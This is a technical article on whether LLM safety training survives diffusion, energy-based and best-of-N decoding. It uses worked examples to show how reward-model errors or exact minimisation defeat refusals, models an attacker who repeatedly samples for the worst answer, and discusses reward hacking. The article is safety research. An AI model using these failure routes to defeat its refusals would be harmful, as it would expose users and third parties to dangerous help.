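# Does safety training transfer to AI models that optimize at inference time?

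## What safety training changes, and four ways a model can produce an output

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its developer first trains it on a huge body of writing, after which it can continue almost any document, including harmful ones. A second, much shorter stage of training turns it into an assistant. This stage includes safety training, in which the developer trains the model to decline requests for help with serious harm and, more generally, to give answers that people rate highly.

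Developers worked out most of these methods on models that use autoregressive sampling, which means they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a distribution that depends on the tokens before it. Models can also produce text in other ways. A diffusion language model starts from masked or noisy text and fills it in over several passes, in any order. An energy-based model assigns every candidate output a number, called its energy, and produces outputs by searching for candidates with low energy. Any model can also write many candidates, from which a second network picks the one it scores highest.

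A decoding procedure is a rule for getting from a trained network to an output. Several of the procedures above involve optimization at inference time, which is when the trained model is answering a user. Safety training that works under one decoding procedure may not work under another, and the reasons for doubt concern what the training changes.

### Refusal training and preference tuning

Refusal training is the simpler method. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. For a request $x$ and a refusal made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the training minimizes

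$-\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the next token. The loss covers only the points that the refusal itself passes through: after the request, after "I", after "I can't". It has no term for what should follow once an answer has already begun "Sure, first you". (The same weights serve both situations, so the training may well carry over, but the loss does not require it.)

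Preference tuning works on whole answers. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. The developer fits a reward model $r(x, y)$ to these judgements, usually so that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function. The developer then adjusts the language model to maximize

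$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))$

or, in words, expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. The reference model is the model as it stood before preference tuning. The KL divergence is the average, over answers the tuned model gives, of the logarithm of how much likelier that answer has become. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the tuned model puts its weight on texts the reference model would almost never write. Beta sets the price of straying.

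The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy. It learned from a limited set of comparisons and can be badly wrong on texts unlike those, so training that maximized reward alone would end up favoring outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

This objective has an exact solution:

$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta) \, / \, Z(x)$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An invented example shows how it behaves. Suppose the reference model refuses some harmful request 20% of the time and helps 80% of the time, and the reward model rates refusals 3 points higher. With beta at 1, the odds of a refusal go up by a factor of $e^3$, about 20, and the model now refuses 83% of the time. With beta at 0.5 it refuses 99% of the time. At no positive beta does the harmful answer vanish. Preference tuning reweights the texts the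 reference model could already produce, and every one of them keeps some probability.

Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, call this kind of distribution a residual energy-based model. It is a base distribution multiplied by $\exp(-E)$, where the energy $E$ is here $-r/\beta$. They also point out that fine-tuning fits such a combined energy once, so the search happens during training, while other methods repeat it for every input. In theory, then, a developer can reach the distribution $\pi^*$ either by changing the weights or by leaving them alone and searching at inference time. In practice, the result of the second method depends on how strongly it optimizes against the reward model and how good that reward model is.

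Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same objective without a separate reward model. Given a tuned model and a reference model, you can rearrange the formula for $\pi^*$ to find the reward that would have produced the tuned model from the reference model, up to a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels when you compare two answers, so DPO can train the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer gain probability, relative to the reference model, faster than the rejected one does. DPO doesn't need to sample answers during training, but it does need the model's probability for a complete answer, which an autoregressive model gives exactly and a diffusion model generally gives only as an estimate.

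### Autoregressive sampling

Suppose a user asks a safety-trained chatbot for help getting into a neighbour's bank account. Under autoregressive sampling, the network reads the request and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token, say "I". The network reads the request plus "I" and computes new probabilities, and the program draws "can't". This repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

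Sampling draws an output from a distribution the model learned earlier, and no step optimizes anything. The developer may sharpen the distribution a little by lowering a setting called temperature, but the procedure is still a draw and uses no gradients.

A refusal arises here in the first few tokens, and it can be lost there too. If the model opens with a refusal in 99 draws out of 100, the remaining draw opens some other way, and everything after it depends on that opening. The procedure can't go back and change it. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026) gives a harmless example, using a diffusion model that Google DeepMind built from its autoregressive Gemma 4. The researchers gave both models a sum and told them to state the answer before the working. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the sum, got −25 and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma also started with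 −1, but in a draft, which it changed to −15 on the next pass and −25 on a later one. The reader saw only the final version.

An autoregressive model that has begun to comply is in the same position as Gemma 4. It can still stop partway and refuse, but it can't remove what it has already written.

### Masked denoising

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the masked form of diffusion that several open models use. The program places a row of mask symbols after the request, one for each position in the answer. The network predicts a distribution for every masked position at once, using the text on both sides. The program fills in some positions, typically those with the most confident predictions, and masks the rest again. The network then predicts again, using the words already filled in, and the process repeats until no masks remain.

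For the bank account request, the model might settle on "I" at the start and a full stop near the end in the first pass, "can't" and "account" in the next, and the words between in later passes. A refusal can start at any position, for example with an offer of legal alternatives in the middle of the answer, and spread outwards.

DiffusionGemma does this with random tokens in place of masks. It starts with a "canvas" of 256 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. On each pass, the network predicts the clean text, and the program ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of the prediction's uncertainty. Starting with the most certain position, it accepts tokens until their summed entropy reaches a small limit, then replaces all the others with fresh random tokens. It stops when the network's average confidence is high and two successive passes give the same text, or after 48 passes. It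 usually takes about 12. Google explains in its documentation that the limit lets only tokens predicted with fairly high confidence shape the canvas and leaves the rest to later passes.

The budget also limits a weakness of parallel prediction. Each pass chooses its tokens independently of one another, given the current canvas, so a single pass could draw "Sure" at position one and "can't" at position four. The DiffusionGemma team acknowledges that this occasionally produces inconsistent text. For a request on the border between help and refusal, the inconsistency could fall on the words that determine whether the response helps or refuses.

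Diffusion models differ in how long they can undo a bad start. In plain masked denoising, a word the program has accepted normally stays, but a doubtful "Sure" is masked again, and a later pass may replace it with a refusal. DiffusionGemma can revise any token in its canvas, the block of text it is working on, until that canvas is finished. It then freezes the canvas and starts the next. In a 600-token answer, this happens twice before the answer is complete, whereas an autoregressive model fixes each token as soon as it generates it.

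He and colleagues saw such reversals in LLaDA-1.5, an open diffusion model. Under adversarial prompts, compliant fragments often appeared in early passes and were replaced by a refusal in later ones. The researchers tracked this by drawing samples at each pass and counting how many contained no phrase from a list of refusal-like expressions, which is a crude test of safety. Under some attacks the count stayed high to the end. To fit the trend toward refusal, they assume that each pass shrinks the distance to safe text by some factor, so their explanation doesn't guarantee a safe output for a new prompt.

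Denoising is mostly sampling, not optimization. The network has learned to remove noise, and doing so repeatedly draws a text from roughly the distribution it learned. DiffusionGemma lowers the temperature as it runs and favors high-confidence tokens, which biases sampling toward likely texts, but it doesn't maximize a score or compute gradients while answering.

Guidance changes this. At each pass the program can use a learned score (any trained network's single-number rating of an output) to nudge the predictions towards text that rates higher, either by following the score's gradient or by trying several versions of the canvas and keeping the best. In Dai and Du's terms, this adds two energies, one for plausible text and one for the extra requirement, so that text with a low total satisfies both. They warn that success depends on how accurate the parts are and on their relative scales.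 With a light weight on the score, guided denoising is still sampling, but biased towards text that rates higher. As the weight grows, everything the original model learned has less influence on the output, including its habit of refusing. If the score rates harmful text low, however, guidance will strengthen the refusal.

### Gradient descent on an energy

An energy $E(x, y)$ defines a distribution in which the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(-E(x,y))$, so lower energy means higher probability. An autoregressive model also defines an energy, the negative logarithm of its probabilities. The third procedure differs from the others in how the program uses the energy.

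Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, built a network that takes a context together with a candidate prediction and returns one number for how badly the two fit. To produce an output, the program starts from a random prediction $\hat{y}$. It computes the energy, then the gradient of the energy with respect to the prediction, and moves the prediction a small step downhill:

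$\hat{y} \leftarrow \hat{y} - \alpha \nabla_{\hat{y}} E(x, \hat{y})$

with $\alpha$ the size of the step. It repeats this until the energy stops falling. The weights of the network do not move at all. The same calculus that usually trains a network here adjusts its answer. Since one cannot take a small step from one word to another, the thing that moves, in text, is a distribution over the vocabulary, which begins as noise and gradually concentrates on a token.

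This is fully optimization, and it uses gradients at every step. The model refuses the bank account request if training has shaped the energy so that descent from a random start leads to a refusal. But descent finds a nearby low point, which need not be the lowest, so one random start may end in a refusal and another in a set of instructions. The energy may also be flawed, so that the network rates some odd candidate far better than any person would. Such inputs are called adversarial examples, and people usually find them by following gradients, which this procedure does in normal operation.

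Even without flaws in the model, minimizing the energy can give different results from sampling, because refusal training sets the total probability of refusals, while a minimizer returns the single most likely text. Take the model from the earlier example, which refuses 83% of the time. If those refusals come in a thousand equally likely wordings, each has a probability of 0.083%, so a single harmful answer with a probability of 0.5% would be the most likely text. Sampling would still return a refusal 83% of the time, but a program that found the exact minimum of the energy would return the harmful answer every time. If the model instead had one standard refusal and many scattered harmful answers, the program would refuse every time, and so do better than sampling.

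Gladstone and colleagues see their model's design as a safeguard. One network both generates outputs and judges them, which they argue removes the adversarial behaviour that appears when a generator works against a separate judge. Their evidence is about the quality of the model's predictions on text and images.

### Search over candidates ranked by a learned score

The fourth procedure works with existing kinds of network. In best-of-N, a program draws N complete answers from an ordinary model, rates each with a learned score, and returns the highest-rated one. In tree search, the program rates unfinished answers, continues the promising ones and drops the others. Both methods optimize the learned score without using gradients, and they can only choose among texts the model has written.

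A refusal now depends on two networks, because the generator must produce one and the score must rank it highest. If the generator complies with the bank account request once in 100 draws, there is a 47% chance that at least one answer in a batch of 64 complies. If the score measures only how complete or detailed an answer is, a compliant answer will be selected whenever there is one, so the failure rate rises from 1% to 47%. But if the score is a reward model that reliably ranks refusals above harmful help, even a generator that complies half the time will rarely cause a failure. In a batch of 8, a harmful answer gets through only if all eight comply, which happens about 0.4% of the time. Search can therefore repair weak refusal training or undo strong refusal training, depending on what the score measures and where it is wrong. Tree search adds another difficulty, since the score must rate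 a partial answer before the harmful part or the refusal has appeared.

These four procedures overlap a good deal. Dai and Du treat selection among samples, search over partial solutions and step-by-step refinement as different ways to minimize one energy. DiffusionGemma denoises within a canvas but generates the canvases in order, like an autoregressive model with very large tokens. The text version of Gladstone and colleagues' model also generates tokens in order, running a separate descent for each one. Best-of-N can be applied to any of them. It is more useful to ask how strongly a system optimizes a learned score, and which score, than whether it has an optimizing architecture.

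### Three senses of transfer

"Does safety training transfer?" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A **decoder change** keeps the weights and replaces the decoding procedure. Adding best-of-N to a finished chatbot is one example. Another is loading DiffusionGemma's weights into the original Gemma 4 architecture, so that the model writes one token at a time instead of denoising. In its makers' tests on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the model scores 69.1% when denoising and 84.2% when writing token by token, with identical weights. The original Gemma 4 scores 88.3%. Given such a large gap in mathematics, it is unsafe to assume that refusal rates stay the same when the decoder changes. The benchmarks in that comparison cover reasoning, knowledge, code, instruction-following and agent tasks, but not refusals.

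**Weight conversion** adapts old weights to a new architecture by further training. DiffusionGemma is the clearest large example. Its makers started from the final public weights of Gemma 4, which had already been through safety training. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists safety measures during training and reports very few policy violations in tests without external filters. At first, the converted weights could not denoise text. The team trained them to do so on ordinary examples, then ran a round of reinforcement learning that both raised reward and reduced the number of passes. The two stages together used less than a tenth of the tokens used to train Gemma 4. The team names helpfulness, mathematical reasoning, coding and instruction-following among the aims of the reinforcement learning round, but not safety.

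Google has published little about whether refusals survived the conversion of Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma. Its model card, *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it*, reports that the model is much safer than the older Gemma 3, seldom refuses without cause, and produced minimal policy violations. The card gives no figures for these claims and no measured safety comparison with Gemma 4, which would show how the conversion affected safety. Its wording also closely follows the Gemma 4 report, including a phrase about results "across all model sizes", although the DiffusionGemma technical report describes only one size. The card's benchmark table does compare the two models on mathematics, code and vision, and DiffusionGemma does worse on nearly every line.

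**Recipe reuse** applies the same training method to a new architecture, with or without inherited weights. For example, developers can train a diffusion model on the same pairs of harmful requests and refusals. DiffusionGemma's supervised training picks a noise level at random, replaces that share of the answer's tokens with random ones, and has the network recover the original. Trained this way on refusals, the network would learn to complete a refusal from any scattered remnant of one, whereas an autoregressive model learns only to continue from its beginning. This may make refusals sturdier, but the remnants all come from refusals, so this loss, like the autoregressive one, has no term for a canvas that already holds half a harmful answer. Preference tuning carries over less directly, because DPO needs the probability of a complete answer. For an energy-based model, the same recipe would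 lower the energy of refusals and raise that of harmful help, but some other kind of text might still have lower energy than both.

### Which designs are in use in late 2026

Most language models are still autoregressive (Constantin, 2026, *Inception's Mercury 3*), partly for economic reasons. A diffusion model does more arithmetic per token but does it in parallel, which saves time when a chip would otherwise be partly idle. DiffusionGemma's makers measured it at nearly 1,500 tokens a second for a single user on one Nvidia H100 chip, against about 300 for an accelerated Gemma 4. At around 32 simultaneous users, the autoregressive model starts to produce more text in total, and large cloud services have far more users than that.

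Diffusion models have nevertheless become commercial products. The Californian company Inception released Mercury 3 on October 19, 2026. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it is more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury, writes over 1,000 tokens a second, and outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the fast, cheap models of OpenAI and Anthropic, on a range of benchmarks. Inception sells access directly and through resellers such as OpenRouter and Vercel, and early customers use the model for customer support, tutoring and web-browsing agents. Dozens of enterprises had already put earlier Mercury models into production in search, voice and coding products, according to Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*. The Mercury 3 announcement covers quality, speed, context length and price, but includes no safety results. The day after the release, Constantin noted that no outside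 group had yet published a test of the model.

Google has two diffusion models. The first, Gemini Diffusion, dates from 2025, and in mid-2026 the DiffusionGemma team still listed it, with Mercury, among the models available only through a company's own interface. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced the second, DiffusionGemma, on June 10, 2026, in *DiffusionGemma*. Its weights are open to download, and Google calls it experimental and recommends it for local use by a few people at a time. Other open diffusion models include LLaDA 2.1 Flash, with 100 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron series.

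Systems that use search are harder to count, because any company can add best-of-N behind the interface of an ordinary autoregressive model, and a user who sees only the winning answer can't tell. By contrast, Gladstone and colleagues reported in July 2025 that there were no publicly known energy-based foundation models, meaning large general-purpose ones.

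## Mathematical results on changing the decoding procedure

Whether a model still refuses after its decoder changes depends on how the new procedure uses the probabilities learned in training. A procedure that samples texts at those probabilities will refuse as often as before, even if its algorithm is very different, but one that searches for the single highest-scoring text may not. One error in the reward model can be enough to make such a search fail every time.

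### Two ways to write one distribution

An autoregressive model scores one token at a time, and an energy-based model scores a whole text at once. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) proved in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that for any model of one kind, there is a model of the other kind that gives every text the same probability. They use rewards instead of energies, so a high reward means a low energy.

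Suppose the reward of a text is a sum of rewards $r(s,y)$, one for each token $y$ given the text $s$ before it. (Any reward fits this form, since you can put all of it on the last token.) The energy-based model gives a text a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The autoregressive model needs a different number, a score $q(s,y)$ for each possible next token, which it exponentiates and normalizes over the vocabulary. The conversion is

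$q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V(sy), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{y'} \exp q(s,y')$

where $sy$ is the text with the new token added, and $V$ is zero once the text has ended. In words, a token's score is its immediate reward plus the log-sum-exp of the scores of whatever can come next. Those scores contain the log-sum-exp of what can follow them, and so on to the end of the text.

Log-sum-exp is a soft maximum that also increases with the number of high-scoring continuations. For two continuations scoring 2 and −3, it gives 2.007, barely above the better score. For two that both score 2, it gives 2.69, and for a thousand that score 2, it gives 8.91. So a token can score well because it leads to one excellent text or to a great many decent ones. Most of the results below depend on replacing the log-sum-exp with an ordinary maximum. The same recursion then finds the text with the lowest energy, and the number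 of decent texts no longer matters.

Converting energy to token scores means working backwards from the ends of all possible texts, which takes computation that grows exponentially with length. Converting token scores to energy takes little computation, because you only subtract $V$ from each score. Dai and Du describe the same relation from the sampler's side. In their account, an autoregressive model draws from an energy-based model step by step, using learned conditional probabilities in place of exact ones that nobody can compute, and loses the global energy in the process. Blondel and colleagues show that fitting next-token probabilities to data in the usual way has the same optimum as fitting the energy, so training a model does not require converting energy to token scores.

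If a developer converted a safety-trained autoregressive model exactly into an energy-based one and sampled from it exactly, the refusal rate would not change. However, both conditions are hard to meet.

The proof treats $q$ and $r$ as unrestricted functions, in effect tables with an entry for every possible text, which real networks can only approximate. For real networks, Blondel and colleagues bound the KL divergence between the two models by $2T$ times the largest error in any token score, where $T$ is the maximum length. With answers of up to 500 tokens and no score off by more than 0.01, the bound is 10. This is too loose to guarantee similar refusal rates, because a divergence of less than 3 already separates a model that refuses 99.9% of the time from one that refuses half the time. Blondel and colleagues also point out that the autoregressive network has the harder task, because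 $q$ must estimate the value of every possible future from the past alone, while an energy-based network can read the finished text in both directions.

The experiments are very small, because checking the mathematics exactly requires summing over all possible texts. The largest setting has 65,536 texts, and the largest network has about 77,000 parameters. At this scale, the two kinds of model reached the same loss at almost the same pace. When nearly all the probability sat on a single text, the two distributions came to agree, but the underlying scores stayed far apart. Matching a model's samples is therefore weak evidence of matching its scores for texts it almost never produces, and descent from a random start may well pass through such texts on its way to an answer.

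### Tuned models as energies

The connection to safety training is closer than a general equivalence. Taking logarithms of the optimum of KL-regularized tuning turns it directly into an energy, up to a constant for each prompt:

$E(x,y) = -\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$

Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that this form comes from the objective, not from any particular algorithm. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods, have the same optimum as DPO, though the methods may differ in how close they get to it.

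Blondel and colleagues explain that developers train a model, even though they already have a formula for the best one, because sampling from the formula is usually intractable. Standard sampling methods take many sequential steps, and in practice people stop them before they converge. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by training an autoregressive model to minimize its KL divergence from the energy-based optimum. Blondel and colleagues describe this as distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one.

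A tuned chatbot therefore samples according to an energy that its developer can also compute directly. The developer can compare two answers by adding each one's reward, divided by beta, to its log probability under the reference model, because the normalizing constant cancels. Blondel and colleagues note that finding the most likely output doesn't require that constant either, which makes minimizing the energy tractable for some sets of outputs where sampling is not. A designer might well choose minimization for that reason alone.

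### Sampling and minimizing the same energy

Consider a harmful request to which the reference model gives three kinds of answer. It refuses with probability 0.30 and complies with probability 0.6999. With probability 0.0001 it writes one particular odd string, which is also harmful. The reward model rates refusals 2 and compliance −3. It ought to give the odd string −3 as well, but it has never seen anything like it and gives it 6. Beta is 1. (All these numbers are invented.)

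| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.3000 | 2 | 2.2167 | 96.7% |
| Compliance | 0.6999 | −3 | 0.0348 | 1.5% |
| Odd string | 0.0001 | 6 | 0.0403 | 1.8% |

The fourth column adds up to 2.2919, and dividing by that total gives the last column. Sampling from the tuned model works tolerably well. The odd string has by far the highest reward, but the reference model gives it such a low probability that the KL penalty holds it to 1.8%. With the correct reward of −3, the model would refuse 98.5% of the time, so the mistake lowers the refusal rate by less than two percentage points.

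A minimizer compares single wordings, however, so split the refusals and the compliant answers into 1,000 equally likely wordings each. Each refusal now has a reference probability of 0.0003 and each compliant answer about 0.0007. The score of a single text, which is its negative energy, is its reward plus its log probability:

- each refusal: $2 + \log 0.0003 = -6.11$
- each compliant answer: $-3 + \log 0.0006999 = -10.26$
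- the odd string: $6 + \log 0.0001 = -3.21$

The odd string has the lowest energy and is about 18 times as likely as any single refusal, so exact minimization always returns it. Sampling from the same energy refuses 96.7% of the time. With the correct reward, the odd string would score −12.21 and minimization would always refuse, which is slightly better than sampling. The reward error therefore lowers the refusal rate by less than two percentage points under sampling, but from 100% to zero under minimization.

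The result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The odd string has the lowest energy whenever there are at least 55 equally likely refusals, and there are far more ways than that to refuse. A stronger KL penalty can make the minimizer refuse, but it also makes a model that samples refuse less often. With 1,000 wordings, beta has to exceed about 3.6 before a refusal has the lowest energy, and at that point a model that samples refuses only 63% of the time.

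Exact minimization is also different from always taking the likeliest next token, a common setting known as greedy decoding. Suppose every refusal opens with "I" and every other answer with "Sure". By the recursion, the score of each opening word sums over everything that can follow, so the tuned model gives "I" 96.7% and "Sure" 3.3%. Greedy decoding picks "I" and ends in a refusal. (The mistaken reward does show up at the first word, since "Sure" would get only 1.5% without it.)

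Lowering the temperature can therefore have opposite effects, depending on what it is applied to. In token-by-token sampling, a lower temperature moves the model towards greedy decoding, and it refuses more. When the temperature applies to the energy of the whole text, lowering it makes the odd string more likely. Doubling every score before sampling raises the string's probability from 1.8% to 25%, and tripling raises it to 86%. An energy-based system that samples at low temperature thus already behaves somewhat like a minimizer.

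The example assumes a search that finds the true minimum, but real searches often stop somewhere else. The example's numbers are invented, but the gap between the most probable text and a typical one also occurs in real models. Researchers have found translation models whose most probable output is often an empty string.

### Tuning for a known procedure

Best-of-N selection lies between sampling and maximizing. Applied to the model above with N = 64, it returns the odd string 68% of the time. One response is to tune the model for the decoding procedure it will run under, and *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this.

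They describe a decoding procedure as a map $\mathcal{T}$ that turns the model's distribution $\pi$ into the distribution $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ of what users receive. For plain sampling the two are the same. They then change the goal of tuning to

$W_r^{\mathcal{T}}(\pi \succ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$

The first term is the inference-time win rate, which is how often the tuned model's answer gets a higher reward $r$ than the reference model's when each model produces one answer through the same procedure. Ties count half. The penalty still applies to the model before the procedure, because the same model has to remain useful for other purposes.

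Ordinary tuning misses this goal because of how best-of-N changes the probability of each answer. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer $y$ by $N\,C(y)^{N-1}$, where $C(y)$ is the share of the model's own answers that $y$ beats. With $N = 4$, the top answer becomes four times as likely and the median answer half as likely. An answer that beats only a fifth of the others keeps about 3% of its former probability. Training that raises a bad answer to mediocre is therefore wasted, since best-of-N would have discarded both.

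Taking the worst of N samples reverses this, with a multiplier of $N(1-C(y))^{N-1}$. Balashankar and colleagues use it to represent an attacker who asks N times and keeps the most harmful reply. The outcome then depends mostly on the model's worst answers, so improving answers that are already good helps little. Ordinary RLHF optimizes the average reward of a single sample, so in general it suits neither case.

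Lemma 1 in their paper establishes that a developer can nevertheless keep the usual training machinery. For any reference model, reward, procedure and positive beta, there is some other reward $\mathcal{R}$ for which ordinary KL-regularized tuning gives the best model under the new goal. The proof takes two lines. Let $\pi^*$ be that best model and set

$\mathcal{R}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$

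Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum of ordinary tuning gives $\pi^*$. The lemma is very general, but it doesn't provide a way to find the model, because writing down the reward requires already knowing it.

Theorem 1 says more about what $\mathcal{R}$ looks like, provided that the procedure responds smoothly to small changes in the model. The best model and its reward must satisfy two equations together:

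$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\mathcal{R}(x,y)/\beta}$

$\mathcal{R}(x,y) = \left. \frac{\partial W_r^{\mathcal{T}}(\pi \succ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid x)}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)} \right|_{\pi = \pi^*}$

The right reward for an answer is the amount by which the win rate after decoding would rise if the model became slightly more likely to write that answer. An answer that the procedure always discards therefore gets a reward of zero. For plain sampling, the reward is the probability that the answer beats a random answer from the reference model. For other procedures, the reward depends on the trained model, which in turn depends on the reward. One could alternate between solving for each, but Balashankar and colleagues say that this is infeasible for real language models and may not reach the optimum.

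Theorem 1 doesn't cover exact minimization. A slight change in probabilities usually doesn't change which text is most probable, so the derivative is zero, and at a tie it doesn't exist. The goal still makes sense, and in the three-answer example the solution is easy to see. The reference model's most probable texts are compliant wordings, each with a probability of 0.07%. Raising a single refusal from 0.03% to just above 0.07% makes minimization return that refusal every time, with a KL divergence of about 0.0002. The resulting model is close to ideal for a minimizer, but sampling from it gives a harmful answer 70% of the time.

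### Calibrating and transforming the reward

The practical method of Balashankar and colleagues avoids the coupled equations in three steps.

1. Calibrate. For each training prompt, draw answers from the reference model (100 in the experiments) and replace an answer's reward with the share of those draws that it beats. The result is a rank $u$ between 0 and 1.
2. Transform. Pass the rank through a function $\Phi$ chosen for the decoding procedure.
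3. Tune. Run ordinary KL-regularized reinforcement learning with $\Phi(u)$ as the reward.

Calibration keeps the order of the rewards but discards their size, so it removes any distortion of the reward model that preserves that order. It also makes $\Phi$ much easier to choose. Balashankar and colleagues prove that, after calibration, the win rate and the KL divergence for best-of-N and worst-of-N depend only on $\Phi$, beta and N, not on the model or the reward. A researcher can therefore search for a good $\Phi$ on a toy model whose answers are numbers between 0 and 1, then use it on a real model.

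For best-of-N, that search gives a function that is nearly flat at low ranks and rises steeply near the top. For worst-of-N, the function is steepest at the lowest ranks. The exponentials $e^{10u}$ and $-e^{-10u}$ are close to the functions for best-of-four and worst-of-four, respectively.

In the example, a refusal has rank 0.85, a compliant answer 0.35 and the odd string almost exactly 1. The table below shows how each reward affects the odd string at the optimum, with beta set so that the tuned model is about equally far from the reference model in every row (a KL divergence of 1.1 to 1.2).

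| Reward used for tuning | Refusals when sampling | Odd string when sampling | Exact minimization returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 96.7% | 1.8% | the odd string |
| Rank | 98.3% | 0.15% | the odd string |
| Rank, transformed for best of four | 63.5% | 12.5% | the odd string |
| Rank, transformed for worst of four | 98.4% | 0.03% | a refusal |

Calibration helps a sampler because the odd string then only ranks first, rather than scoring four points above a refusal. The best-of-four transformation more than reverses this benefit, since it magnifies differences at the top of the scale, where the reward model is wrong. The worst-of-four transformation treats everything near the top as about equally good, so the outcome depends on the reference model, which assigns the odd string a lower probability than any single refusal. This result is fragile, because with 10,000 wordings of refusal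 instead of 1,000, the odd string would win again.

### What the experiments measured

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on PaLM 2, an older Google language model, using three public sets of human preferences. These were Anthropic's sets on helpfulness and harmlessness, and a set on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers compared the method with ordinary RLHF and with three methods designed to do well on the standard win rate, at a range of KL penalties.

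The method raised the inference-time win rate by 3–8% over the best competing method. For the best of four samples, the gain was up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summaries. The safety gain was narrower, at up to 5% for the worst of four samples on the harmlessness data. The method still beat the competing methods when the number of samples, N, was 32, and its lead on the two best-of-N tasks was larger than at N = 4. Using an exponential mattered more than which one was used. The versions designed for two and four samples both beat the competing methods at N = 2, 4 and 32, so a developer who guesses N wrongly still keeps some of the benefit.

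The win rate on harmlessness is the share of cases in which the judge, a larger PaLM 2 model, prefers the tuned model's worst answer to the reference model's worst answer. Both answers may be harmful, so a 5% gain doesn't show that attacks succeed less often. The judge agrees with human preferences about 77% of the time, which is close to how often human raters agree with one another on these tasks, but its errors could still be larger than the gains.

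In a side experiment directly relevant to refusals, they altered the harmlessness data so that preferred answers began with "Sorry, I can't help you with that". They trained reward models on this data, then tested them on data where the worse answer had the phrase. Reward models trained with calibration kept more of their accuracy than uncalibrated ones, which relied more on the apology itself. This can easily happen when most good answers to harmful requests start the same way.

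### Assumptions about the procedure and the reward

The cleanest of these theorems assume that answers form a continuum and that no two have the same reward. Balashankar and colleagues regard these assumptions as a reasonable approximation when every answer is improbable, and their algorithm doesn't rely on them. Two other assumptions matter more for safety.

The developer must know the decoding procedure in advance. This is realistic for a company that runs best-of-N on its own servers. It is much less realistic for open weights, which anyone can run with a different decoder, or for attacks, because the developer won't know the attacker's N and the attacker may use a more sophisticated method than repeated sampling.

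The learned reward $r$ must also be accurate for the answers it scores highly. The theory measures success by the same $r$ that it optimizes, so an answer mistakenly scored 6 counts as a good one. According to *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026), theoretical work on aligning models at inference time usually doesn't analyse how well the learned reward estimates the true one, and instead includes the error as a term in its bounds. The ranks are also only estimates. With 100 draws, every rank is within 0.14 of its true value with 95% confidence, which is adequate for typical answers, but a string that turns up once in 10,000 draws will almost never be in the sample.

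*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) treats best-of-N and its relatives as approximate ways to sample from the reward-weighted reference model. It adds an adjustable temperature for the reference model and a calibrated mix of components to limit reward hacking. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that well-tuned best-of-N is optimal for win rate but remains open to reward hacking, and that a modified version removes this weakness. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) extends training for a chosen multi-sample strategy to supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, which could be useful for refusal training.

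Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, object that the calibrate-and-transform method works only for best-of-N-type procedures, win rates and a single reward. Their algorithm has none of these restrictions. It repeatedly replaces the objective with a linear approximation around the current model. They prove that it converges for best-of-N, but the proof applies to distributions rather than network weights.

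A small example shows how much the best model depends on the decoder. Answers are numbers between 0 and 1. One reward is highest at 0 and the other at 1, and the user picks which to apply at inference time. Ordinary tuning on the average of the two rewards produces a model that always answers 0.5 and scores 0.75 on either reward. If users will draw two answers and keep the better one, the best model spreads its answers evenly over the whole range and scores 0.83. With more draws, it should favour the extremes. But if a user draws only one answer from the model tuned for two draws, it scores 0.67, which is worse than the ordinarily tuned model.

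## Experiments with best-of-N selection by a learned reward

Best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N answers, is the simplest form of optimization at inference time. Researchers can increase N gradually, so the method has become a standard way to test how far they can optimize a learned reward before true quality falls.

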